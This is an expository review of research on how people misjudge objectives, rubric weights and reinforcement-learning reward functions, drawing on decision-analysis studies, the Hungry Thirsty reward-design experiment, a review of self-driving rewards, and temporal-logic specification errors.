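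To test whether people overestimate extreme events more, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people recruited online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, people tended to overestimate the more extreme ones more (rank correlation 0.46). They overestimated murders by a factor of 159 and underestimated headaches by 4 percent. But murders are also far rarer than headaches, and people tend to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones, so rarity may explain part of the pattern. The paper also describes a gambling experiment that controlled for rarity by making an extreme and a moderate outcome occur equally often. Most people still thought of the extreme outcome first.

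However, people who learn about risks from their own experience tend to underweight rare outcomes, probably because they have seen few or none. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity. People underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also extreme, but they still underweighted it. So a designer who has watched a robot run smoothly for months will probably worry too little about the pond, even though falling in would be a disaster. Someone who reads about the accident in a report may worry too much, because people tend to overweight small probabilities that are described to them.

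### Instructions that grow by patches

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence about how people instruct AI systems. In the study, ten people without AI expertise tried to improve a chatbot's prompt, or written instructions. Their tool was built to support systematic testing, but they mostly tried things as they occurred to them. They also generalised too readily. A participant might decide after one failure that the model could not do something at all, or after one success that the problem was solved.

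Ten people are too few to show how common this is, and the study had no comparison group. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, which followed instructions much less reliably than current models do, so the specific failures are out of date. But people may well still judge an instruction by a single reply, since that habit depends on the person and not on the model. Better models might even encourage it, because a first reply that looks right gives people little reason to try a second. Some changes made after one reply are reasonable, though, because reading outputs can also teach people what they want.

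What people do after a failure matters too. *People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) found that people tend to improve things by adding to them, even when taking something away would work better. In one experiment, participants had to stabilise a Lego roof that rested on a single block at one corner. They earned a dollar for succeeding and paid ten cents for each brick they added. The best solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit flat. Only 41 percent did so unprompted, compared with 61 percent of those reminded that removing bricks was free. Participants could have worked out for themselves what the reminder told them, so presumably at least some of those who didn't get it had not thought of removing anything.

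Explaining overgrown prompts and rubrics this way requires extrapolating from Lego to objectives. Designers also have good reasons to add criteria. People leave out about half of what matters to them, so a failure often reveals a missing criterion. Deleting an old criterion may also bring back the problem it was written to solve.

Adding a criterion can still go wrong, as the fever rubric shows. Suppose its designer notices that answers now send too many children to hospital, and adds a criterion with a weight of 0.9 for avoiding unnecessary visits. The weights then add up to 3.9. For the eight-year-old with a mild fever, an answer that meets the three original criteria and recommends staying at home scores 2.9 ÷ 3.9, or 0.74. The same answer with an unnecessary trip to hospital still scores higher, at 3.0 ÷ 3.9, or 0.77. Limiting the earlier criterion to young babies would have solved the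 problem without adding another criterion. To test whether designers overlook such fixes, researchers could give two groups the same overgrown rubric, remind one group that they may delete or narrow criteria, and compare how many each group removes.

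## Do the weights people assign match their priorities?

After choosing criteria, a designer has to decide how much each one counts. People can get this wrong even when they know their own priorities, because a weight's effect depends on the range of the scores it multiplies. Most of the evidence comes from decision analysis, whose practitioners help people choose among cars, jobs or pollution-control plans, so it applies to designers only by analogy. But the arithmetic applies exactly, because a weighted rubric uses the same formula.

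### What a weight means

Decision analysts call the formula the additive value model. It multiplies an option's score on each attribute by the weight of that attribute and adds up the results:

v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here a is the option, vᵢ(a) is its score on attribute i, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. The weights usually add up to 1. The model works only if the value of doing well on one attribute does not depend on the scores on the others. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, remarks that this condition often fails and that analysts usually don't check it. The fever rubric also violates this condition, because the right dose is worth little in an answer that also contains a dangerous falsehood.

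In this model, a weight expresses how much it matters to move an attribute from its worst level to its best. In everyday talk, people use "importance" more loosely. Pöyhönen points out that someone can sincerely call salary their most important goal and still turn down a worse job that pays ten Finnish marks more.

Suppose a designer scores a question-answering system on correctness and response time. Correctness runs from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a fully right one. For time, the slowest answer in the batch gets 0 and the fastest gets 1. In the first batch, times run from 1 second to 61, and the designer thinks saving those 60 seconds is worth as much as turning a wrong answer into a right one. Weights of 0.5 each match that priority exactly.

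Then faster hardware cuts the times to between 1 and 3 seconds. If every second matters equally, the full range of times is now worth only 2/60 of what it was. The general rule is

new weight ∝ old weight × r ÷ R

where R is the old range and r the new one. The weight for time should fall to 0.5 × 2/60, or 0.017, while correctness stays at 0.5. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.97 for correctness and 0.03 for time.

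If the designer leaves both weights at 0.5, a completely wrong answer that takes 1 second scores 0.5, and an answer that is 90 percent right but takes 3 seconds scores 0.45. Training would then favour fast, wrong answers, even though neither the designer's priorities nor the numbers in the rubric have changed. With the corrected weights, the same answers score 0.03 and 0.87. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns more generally that if the weights stay constant, the final ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales.

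### Weights that barely move

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied attribute ranges and checked whether people adjusted their weights to match. Their index of adjustment is 1 when people adjust as much as the rule requires and 0 when they do not adjust at all. According to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, the results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. People adjusted too little under both methods tested, but the shortfall was smaller when the researchers inferred weights statistically from people's judgements than when they asked people directly for ratios of importance.

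How much people adjust their weights to the range depends heavily on how they are asked. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. People who rated importance directly hardly responded to the range, with an index of 0.12 in Monat's summary. Swing weighting, which asks about the change from worst to best, reached 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing someone would give up for another, reached 0.63 to 0.78.

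Some older experiments found that people did not adjust their weights at all when the range of values changed. Monat describes one that is fairly close to rubric writing. In 1976, Levin, Kim and Corry had college students judge other students' performance from their mid-term and final exam grades. Widening or narrowing the range of grades did not change how much weight the judges gave each exam.

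People may, quite reasonably, be judging importance across all the options they consider plausible, not just those the analyst presents. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) reached this conclusion in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, after running two of the early experiments. Beattie and Baron's 1991 experiments fit this idea. Five of the six found no response to range. The sixth found a substantial response, but it used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew, so they could rely only on the ranges they were given.

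On this view, a designer who says that speed matters as much as correctness is thinking of ordinary waits, perhaps up to a minute. The mistake happens when the scoring code applies that weight to a range of 2 seconds. The evidence for this idea is mixed. When von Nitzsch and Weber asked for weights based on people's intuitive ranges, those weights were no better than the others. Monat objects that they never asked people where those ranges began and ended.

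Adjusting a weight partway may not be enough. In the response-time example, a designer who moved the time weight a third of the way from 0.5 to 0.03 would set it at 0.34. An answer that is 40 percent right and takes 1 second would then score 0.61, which is still higher than the 0.59 scored by an answer that is 90 percent right and takes 3 seconds.

Monat gives a similar example with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, the cheapest car scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the most expensive scores 3 × 0.1 × 10 = 3, although the most expensive is the best in everything but price. Even with an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat built the example to produce this failure, and accepts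 that under-adjustment makes no difference to many decisions. It causes problems when a heavily weighted attribute hardly varies between the options.

This can easily happen in training, because a system's answers may become more alike on some criteria as it improves. Code that rescales every score to the current batch will then magnify the small differences that remain.

### Splitting a criterion into parts

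The level of detail in a list also affects weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight the same three objectives, described by three to six attributes in all. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The researchers suggest that attributes come to mind more easily when they are spelled out, much as naming a car's possible faults makes them seem more likely.

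Suppose, for example, that the designer of the fever rubric finds "gives the right dose of medicine" too vague and replaces it with three criteria: the answer names a suitable medicine, gives the amount for the child's weight, and says how long to wait between doses. The designer considers each one Important, so each gets a weight of 0.7.

| Criterion | Weight before (share of total) | Weight after (share of total) |
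|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 1.0 (50%) | 1.0 (29%) |
| Dose of medicine | 0.7 (35%) | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 (62%) |
| How to take a temperature | 0.3 (15%) | 0.3 (9%) |

Before the split, an answer that covered the warning signs and the thermometer but not the medicine scored 0.65, and one that covered only the medicine scored 0.35. After the split, they score 0.38 and 0.62. The designer only wanted to make one criterion clearer, but splitting it reversed the ranking. Keeping the old balance would require a weight of about 0.23 for each part, but the lowest weight among the labels used by Gunjal and colleagues is 0.3, for Optional criteria.

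In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose that people start by dividing the weight equally among the listed criteria and then adjust too little. With three criteria, each would start at 33 percent. If one of them were split into three, there would be five criteria, and the three parts would start at a combined 60 percent.

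Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the early experiments drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. The finding must still hold for some people, because the average weight of a split objective cannot rise unless some individual weights do. Their later paper with Vrolijk, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, reports an experiment in which splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. Its explanation is that the numbers people give mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and contain little information about how much more one matters than another.

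Splitting a criterion in two can change its share of the total weight. Suppose a designer ranks three criteria, A, B and C, and gives them 3, 2 and 1 points, so A has half the total. The designer then splits A into two criteria and assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1 points by rank. If the parts of A rank first and second, A's share rises to 70 percent. If they rank second and last, it falls to 40 percent.

Warning people about this bias does not reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja studied it among local residents and university students in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system (*The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, 2008). Marttunen, Belton and Lienert cite that study as one of two in which the bias appeared even though the researchers had told participants to avoid it (*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, 2018).

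Many analysts set weights in two stages, first for broad headings and then for the criteria under each. Adding a criterion to a heading then need not increase the heading's total, but it can leave each criterion under that heading with too little weight. If "safety" and "medicine" get half the weight each, and safety has one criterion while medicine has three, the safety criterion gets 0.5 and each medicine criterion averages 0.17. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, nearly all weighted in stages, and found signs that having more criteria under some headings than others affected the weights in this way. They found no evidence that people give everything equal weight. This is some evidence against explanations in which people start from equal weights, though people who started there and adjusted a long way would not end up with equal weights either.

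### Stated weights and implied weights

Another way to check a designer's weights is to compare them with the weights implied by the designer's own ratings of whole answers. The designer rates a few dozen answers, each with known scores on every attribute, and a statistical procedure such as regression finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, did something similar with two stockbrokers, who used 11 factors about each company to judge how much its shares were likely to grow. For both brokers, the effect of one factor often depended on the others. No fixed set of weights can fully describe such judgements, so any rubric with fixed weights would get some cases wrong.

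When researchers also asked people to state their weights, the stated weights often differed from the ones implied by their judgments. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971) and concluded that people overstate how much they rely on minor factors and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. For example, a designer might state weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for tone, while their ratings of whole answers imply 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. A correct answer that is muddled and rude would then tie with a wrong one that is clear and polite under the stated weights, but win by 0.8 to 0.2 under the implied ones.

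*Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Rezaei that found the same flattening in a task where the right weights were known. People set the weights of less important attributes too high and those of more important attributes too low, whether they started from the most important attribute or the least important one.

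Others doubt that self-knowledge is as poor as the early comparisons suggested. Reilly and Doherty (1989), in *A Note on the Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Research*, found that many students could pick out their own implied weights from a set that included other people's. They evidently knew something about how they judged, even if they could not state it in numbers.

Part of the disagreement may also come from comparing weights that mean different things. Implied weights depend on the options in the sample. If every answer took between 1 and 3 seconds, the designer's ratings would hardly respond to time, and the regression would give it almost no weight. The same designer, thinking of waits of a minute, might say that time matters a great deal, and each weight would be accurate for the waits it covers. Marttunen and colleagues add that when two methods give different weights, nobody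 can tell which set reflects the person's real opinion.

The implied weights were less sensitive than directly stated ones to both of the errors already described. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller range error with regression, and Weber and colleagues found that splitting had somewhat less effect on weights derived from overall judgements. A sensible approach for a designer would be to rate some whole answers before setting any weights, and then look closely at the pairs that the rubric puts in the opposite order. Either the ratings or the rubric could be wrong. For example, a designer who rates answers by overall impression may miss a dosing error that the rubric would have caught.

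### Overweighted stand-ins

Designers often cannot score what they care about and have to score something related to it, which decision analysts call a proxy attribute. ("Proxy" here means a single criterion, not the whole written objective.) Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, studied how people weight proxies when choosing between ways to control pollution. People systematically gave too much weight to the level of emissions, which was the proxy, compared with the level of illness, which was what ultimately mattered.

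The correct weight for a stand-in depends on how much the real goal changes when the stand-in goes from its worst level to its best. Suppose a designer wants accurate answers but rewards citations because checking facts is slow. Going from certainly wrong to certainly accurate is worth 1.0. If answers with five citations are accurate 80 percent of the time and answers with none are accurate 70 percent of the time, then going from no citations to five should get a weight of only 0.1. A designer who thinks "accuracy is essential, and this is my measure of accuracy" may give it the full 1.0, which makes citations count ten times too much relative to everything else in the rubric.

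Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, advise avoiding stand-ins for a goal where possible. Otherwise, they recommend modelling how the stand-in affects the goal and asking people to weight only the goal. The designer may not know this relationship, and it may change during training. The 10-point gap in accuracy comes from answers produced without training to include citations, and a system rewarded for citations could learn to add irrelevant ones. A correct weight at the start limits the damage but cannot prevent this, just as no weight on average speed would have made the traffic system account for the cars waiting on the ramp.

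### Swing weighting

Swing weighting tries to prevent range errors by never asking how important anything is. It asks people to compare specific changes. In the version that Monat tested, the steps are:

1. Write down the worst and best level of each attribute among the actual options.
2. Imagine an option with the worst level of everything.
3. Choose the one attribute you would most like to move to its best level, then the next, until you have ranked them all.
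4. Give the first change 100 points, and give each of the others points in proportion to it.
5. Divide each number by the total.

For the question-answering system after the hardware upgrade, the imagined answer is completely wrong and takes 3 seconds. The designer would fix correctness first, so that change gets 100 points. Cutting the time from 3 seconds to 1 might be worth 3 points by comparison. The weights are then 100/103 and 3/103, or about 0.97 and 0.03, as they should be. The ranking in step 3 also helps the designer catch weights in the wrong order, a mistake that occurs even in rubrics written by experts.

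Swing weighting clearly improves on direct ratings but doesn't solve the problem. In Fischer's experiments, swing weights responded to the range, but by less than the rule requires. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* tested four methods and likewise found that swing and trade-off weights responded more to the range than did direct ratios or the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare attributes two at a time.

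Monat is more critical. In one experiment, 42 graduate students and staff weighted the attributes of three cars whose prices were within $200 of each other. Swing weighting put the car that was best on everything but price first for 41 of them. But for six it put the worst of the three above the middle one, which Monat counts as a mistake. In a similar experiment with televisions, the same happened for 23 percent of participants. The six in the car experiment had given the $200 price difference a median weight of 0.33, against 0.11 for the rest, so they were apparently still thinking about the importance of price in general.

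"Mistake" may be too strong here, because a buyer could reasonably prefer the worst car to the middle one. It was $100 cheaper, got one mile per gallon less, and scored one point lower out of ten for style.

Monat proposes keeping ordinary importance weights but fixing the ends of the scales. People name a price they would consider terrible and one they would consider excellent, whether or not any car on offer costs that much, and these are scored 0 and 10. Using this method, everyone in the car experiment ranked the three cars as Monat expected, and most participants found it easier than swing weighting. But how much each dollar counts now also depends on the prices people name. Participants' terrible prices ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, with an average of about $31,000. If the excellent price is $18,000, someone who names $60,000 as the terrible price instead of $31,000 makes each dollar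 count for less than a third as much, unless they raise the weight to compensate.

With fixed scales, the designer of a learning system doesn't have to revisit the weights whenever the range of outputs changes. If 61 seconds always scores 0 and 1 second always scores 1, the designer can keep the original weights of 0.5. The answer that is 90 percent right and takes 3 seconds then scores 0.93, and the instant wrong answer still scores 0.5. The designer can use swing weighting once, on the fixed range, to set the weights in the first place.

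Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend checking swing weights against a few direct trade-offs, but the answers to those also depend on how the questions are asked. Sun and colleagues had 336 people weigh the attributes of apartments through trade-off questions, and the weights shifted depending on whether the questions used the most or the least important attribute as the point of comparison. Using both reduced the bias. Designers who tune reward weights by trial and error can also check them by watching what the trained system does. But a trade-off question takes much less effort than a training run, and for the unadjusted rubric it would have been enough to ask designers whether they would accept a completely wrong answer to save two seconds.

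## What goes wrong when experts write reward functions?

The evidence so far comes mostly from people choosing schools, cars and pollution controls, but researchers have also watched people trained in reinforcement learning write reward functions and checked published ones for faults. Many of these functions rewarded behaviour that their designers clearly did not want, even in a task simple enough to describe in a paragraph.

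### Four numbers to fill in

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour to train an agent in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the game's 200 steps as possible.

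Participants wrote a reward by filling in four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor. A correct reward follows directly from the aim, giving 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. The four numbers are then [0, 0, 1, 1], in the order "hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither". All the available algorithms could learn from this reward.

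The group consisted of one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Some had done research with reinforcement learning, but passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify, so a few were experts only in a loose sense. They had a reason to try hard because the designers of the ten best agents each received an extra $10.

To test a reward, the researchers calculated the best possible behaviour under it, using the participant's discount factor. They then compared the time an agent behaving this way would spend without hunger to the time achieved under [0, 0, 1, 1]. If the two matched, the reward was valid for that layout. A reward could not fail this test just because an agent learned slowly or had bad luck.

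The task called for a reward that worked in every layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83 percent) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47 percent) were valid when they were in opposite corners. The program picked a layout at random for each training run, and a third of the layouts had food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained the required minimum of three agents had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing such a layout.

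All but one participant (97 percent) also used shaping, which means rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In this task, that usually meant points for not being thirsty, or a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty. Shaping was unnecessary here and led to most of the problems.

### Good states and good totals

Booth and colleagues went through the transcripts to find out how participants had chosen their numbers. Most (83 percent) had ranked the four states from best to worst and picked numbers to match. Only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Non-experts who reward an agent by hand, step by step, tend to make the same mistake.

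One participant, P25, ranked having neither need as best, being only hungry second, being only thirsty third, and having both needs as worst. P25 gave these states rewards of 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1, respectively. Each value is reasonable for its state, but the agent's best plan under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for the whole game.

Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which was valid in the easy layouts and invalid in the hardest ones. A simplified version of the game shows why. Assume that thirst returns exactly ten steps after the agent leaves the water, and that the food is d steps away. On each trip, the agent then

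- walks to the food for d steps, hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.5 a step;
- eats for 10 − d steps and earns 1 a step;
- walks back for d steps, hungry and thirsty, and loses 0.05 a step.

The total reward over 10 + d steps is 0.5d + (10 − d) − 0.05d = 10 − 0.55d. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step.

| Distance to food | Trip, reward per step | Staying at the water, reward per step | Steps without hunger on each trip |
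|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.35 ÷ 13 = 0.64 | 0.5 | 7 of 13 |
| 9 | 5.05 ÷ 19 = 0.27 | 0.5 | 1 of 19 |

When the food is 3 steps away, the agent goes to eat. When it is 9 steps away, the agent gets more reward by never eating, even though one step in 19 without hunger is better than none. The change happens at about 4.8 steps. These figures are not exact for the real game, where thirst arrives at random, sometimes before the agent has reached the food. But the full calculation by Booth and colleagues also found that the agent stays at the water, hungry, in the hardest layout.

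In the simplified game, P23's room for error depended on the distance to the food. If being hungry but not thirsty earns b, the trip is worth making only when b is less than 1 − 0.105d, where d is the number of steps to the food. So b must be below 0.685 when the food is 3 steps away, and below 0.055 when it is 9 steps away. Changing P23's first 0.5 to 0 would have worked at either distance. A ranking of states could not have revealed this, because 0 and 0.5 both fall between the rewards for the worst and best states.

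During the study, participant P23 remarked that rewarding the hungry-but-not-thirsty state was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted a reward function that gave a reward for that state. P23 understood that rewards add up, but a designer also has to work out how small the reward must be for the agent to keep looking for food, and that depends on the distance to the food.

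### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Most designers choose reward values by trial and error. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward this way. In the experiment, participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. After enough tuning, a reward may be overfitted, working well only with the algorithm and settings the designer used.

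The researchers first looked for this in simulation. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one setting, ranked the rewards again, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, tau was 0.07, meaning that only about 54 percent of reward pairs kept their order, barely more than chance. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 6 steps per game without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, and 47 at 0.8.

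Not all of this is overfitting, because changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best, as it did in the courtyard. The researchers had also removed only the most obviously wrong rewards from the 5,196. But the learning rate doesn't affect which behaviour is best, and changing it still gave a tau of just 0.11. Switching algorithms also mostly gave values near zero. For two of the four algorithms, the best reward tested was the plain [0, 0, 1, 1].

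Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues classed 15 of them as having overfitted. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With a standard algorithm called DDQN, an agent trained on the first reward spent about 28 steps per game without hunger, while one trained on the second spent almost none. The rewards differ mostly in scale, since dividing the second by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1]. Multiplying a reward by 100 does not change the best behaviour, but it can make an algorithm learn poorly if its settings suit smaller numbers.

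The count of 15 participants who overfit is probably too high. A participant counted as overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one by about 4 steps per game with any of three standard algorithms. The researchers did not check whether the final reward had worked better with the participant's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may just have picked a worse reward.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the agent learn. A designer can tune the second freely and use the first to judge the results.

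The study tested only 30 people in one small domain, Hungry Thirsty. A 95 percent confidence interval for the 47 percent runs from about 30 to 64. Grid size may also matter: 4 of the 12 people who used a 6 × 6 grid wrote a reward that was valid in the hardest layout, compared with 10 of the 18 who used a 4 × 4 grid. The task also rules out some kinds of error. Participants received a complete list of what could earn reward, so they could not overlook a relevant factor, and they knew the true objective exactly, which designers rarely do. The study is good evidence that trained people misjudge how rewards add up, but it cannot show how common this is compared with leaving something out.

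### Published rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. They studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors for details. They developed eight checks for reward functions and counted the failures on five. The number of papers assessed varies by check because some papers did not give enough information.

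| Problem | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|
| The reward includes shaping | 13 of 19 |
| Crashing halfway earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| The reward accepts more crashes than a drunk teenager would have | 9 of 9 |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

The second row shows the same mistake as P23's on a larger scale. If a reward gives 1 point for every 100 metres and takes away 10 for a crash, a car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, while a parked car earns nothing. The car collects the 1-point reward 50 times before it crashes, so the penalty is too small, even though 10 may look severe beside 1.

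For the third row, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each reward would tolerate. They looked for the probability p of a safe trip at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(safe trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. With returns of 0 for parking, 10 for a safe trip and −50 for a crash, p is 5/6. This reward would favour driving over parking even if nearly one trip in six ended in a crash. The most cautious of the nine published rewards would still approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

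One of the nine papers was about a racing game, which shouldn't be judged by the safety standards of real roads. An agent that is penalized too heavily for each crash may also learn never to move, which is an argument for leniency. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a low crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the temporary reduction is part of the training method and not of the objective. Their calculations also ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, so the results describe the task as written more than the behaviour of the trained agents.

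Shaping was common here too. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, or penalised them for changing lanes. Keeping to a lane usually goes with good driving, but a car sometimes has to change lanes to give a pedestrian more room. Two of the uncounted checks are for missing considerations, such as passenger comfort, and for considerations counted twice, as when a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both punish damage to the car. The last check is for loopholes in agents' learned behaviour. The review found no disastrous ones, perhaps because trial and error had already removed them.

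Designers can shape a reward without changing the best behaviour. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a value Φ(s), and the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the courtyard, let Φ be 2 at the gate and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Stepping up to the gate adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the reward, each extra step spent there subtracts 0.2, and moving on subtracts 2. After discounting, these changes sum to zero whether the robot passes through the gate or stays there forever, so staying no longer earns more than delivering the parcel. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that in tasks with no fixed end, this kind of shaping never changes the ranking of behaviours that start from the same states. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers. Eight of them used shaping, and none of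 those eight discussed such a guarantee.

### Writing the task as logic

A designer who distrusts numerical rewards can write rules instead. Engineers often write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", because a computer can check whether a plan obeys them. But people also make systematic errors in temporal logic, both when they write rules and when they check them.

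Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after watching a roboticist make a mistake while explaining temporal logic. Nobody spoke up, though the audience included people who knew the subject. The team then tested students who had taken classes on it and 29 researchers who had used it before. When translating English sentences into logic, as someone writing an objective must, the students got 47 percent wrong and the researchers 28 percent. Error rates were lower in the other direction, at about 23 percent for students and 15 percent for researchers.

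The most common mistake in writing was leaving out "always". For the parcel robot, the rule "always (not in the flower bed)" keeps it off the flowers for the whole trip. Without "always", the rule applies only to the first moment, so a robot that starts on the path can enter the flower bed later without breaking it. Some students also assumed that anything they did not mention would stay as it was. In both cases, people omitted something that an English-speaking reader would have filled in.

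Having people check somebody else's rules does not reliably catch mistakes. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people the rules for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer yes, or they could answer no and say whether some plans would lose or the rules allowed no plan at all. The average score was 45 percent. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering yes every time would have scored about 50 percent.

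Participants leaned towards answering yes, and did especially badly when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Presenting the rules in English or as a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy. The 13 people familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

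Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether people who might otherwise stop at the first winning plan do better when they have to look for losing ones. The study used 55 people and a similar game. One group had to draw three winning plans before accepting a set of rules, or one losing plan before rejecting it. A second group did the same but was told whether each plan obeyed the rules, and a control group simply answered. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, which was 65 percent overall, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The scoring may have hidden some benefit of feedback, because people in that group who gave up on drawing a plan and guessed got no credit, even when they were right.

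*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to avoid writing formulas. The user marks examples of behaviour as acceptable or not, and each answer eliminates every formula that is inconsistent with it. If each example split the remaining formulas in half, 20 answers would be enough to pick one out of a million. The method relies on users being better at judging behaviour than at writing rules for it.

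### Comparing whole behaviours

The same idea helps people who write reward functions. P23 would surely have agreed that fetching food is better than standing at the water for the whole game, but it was hard to see that the four numbers implied the opposite.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes such conflicts visible without training an agent. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same examples by their returns, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

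σ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, like the version of Kendall's tau it is based on.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car whose returns are 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. They add a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above parking, but most people would rank it below. The reward orders the other five pairs as people would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. That score looks fairly good even though the reward favors a 10 percent chance of a crash over parking.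 Because the coefficient counts all disagreements equally, designers also need to look at which pairs are in the wrong order.

To test the coefficient, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and showed them how an expert would rank 12 example games. With no further help, participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. With the coefficient, they did so 93 percent of the time, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised this only to 95 percent. Participants also found the task less demanding with the coefficient.

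The test conditions favoured the coefficient. The researchers had deliberately included rewards that rank states by how good they are, which is the mistake the coefficient is best at detecting. The expert's ranking came from the true objective, so it contained no human error. The task was also to choose between two rewards, which is easier than writing one.

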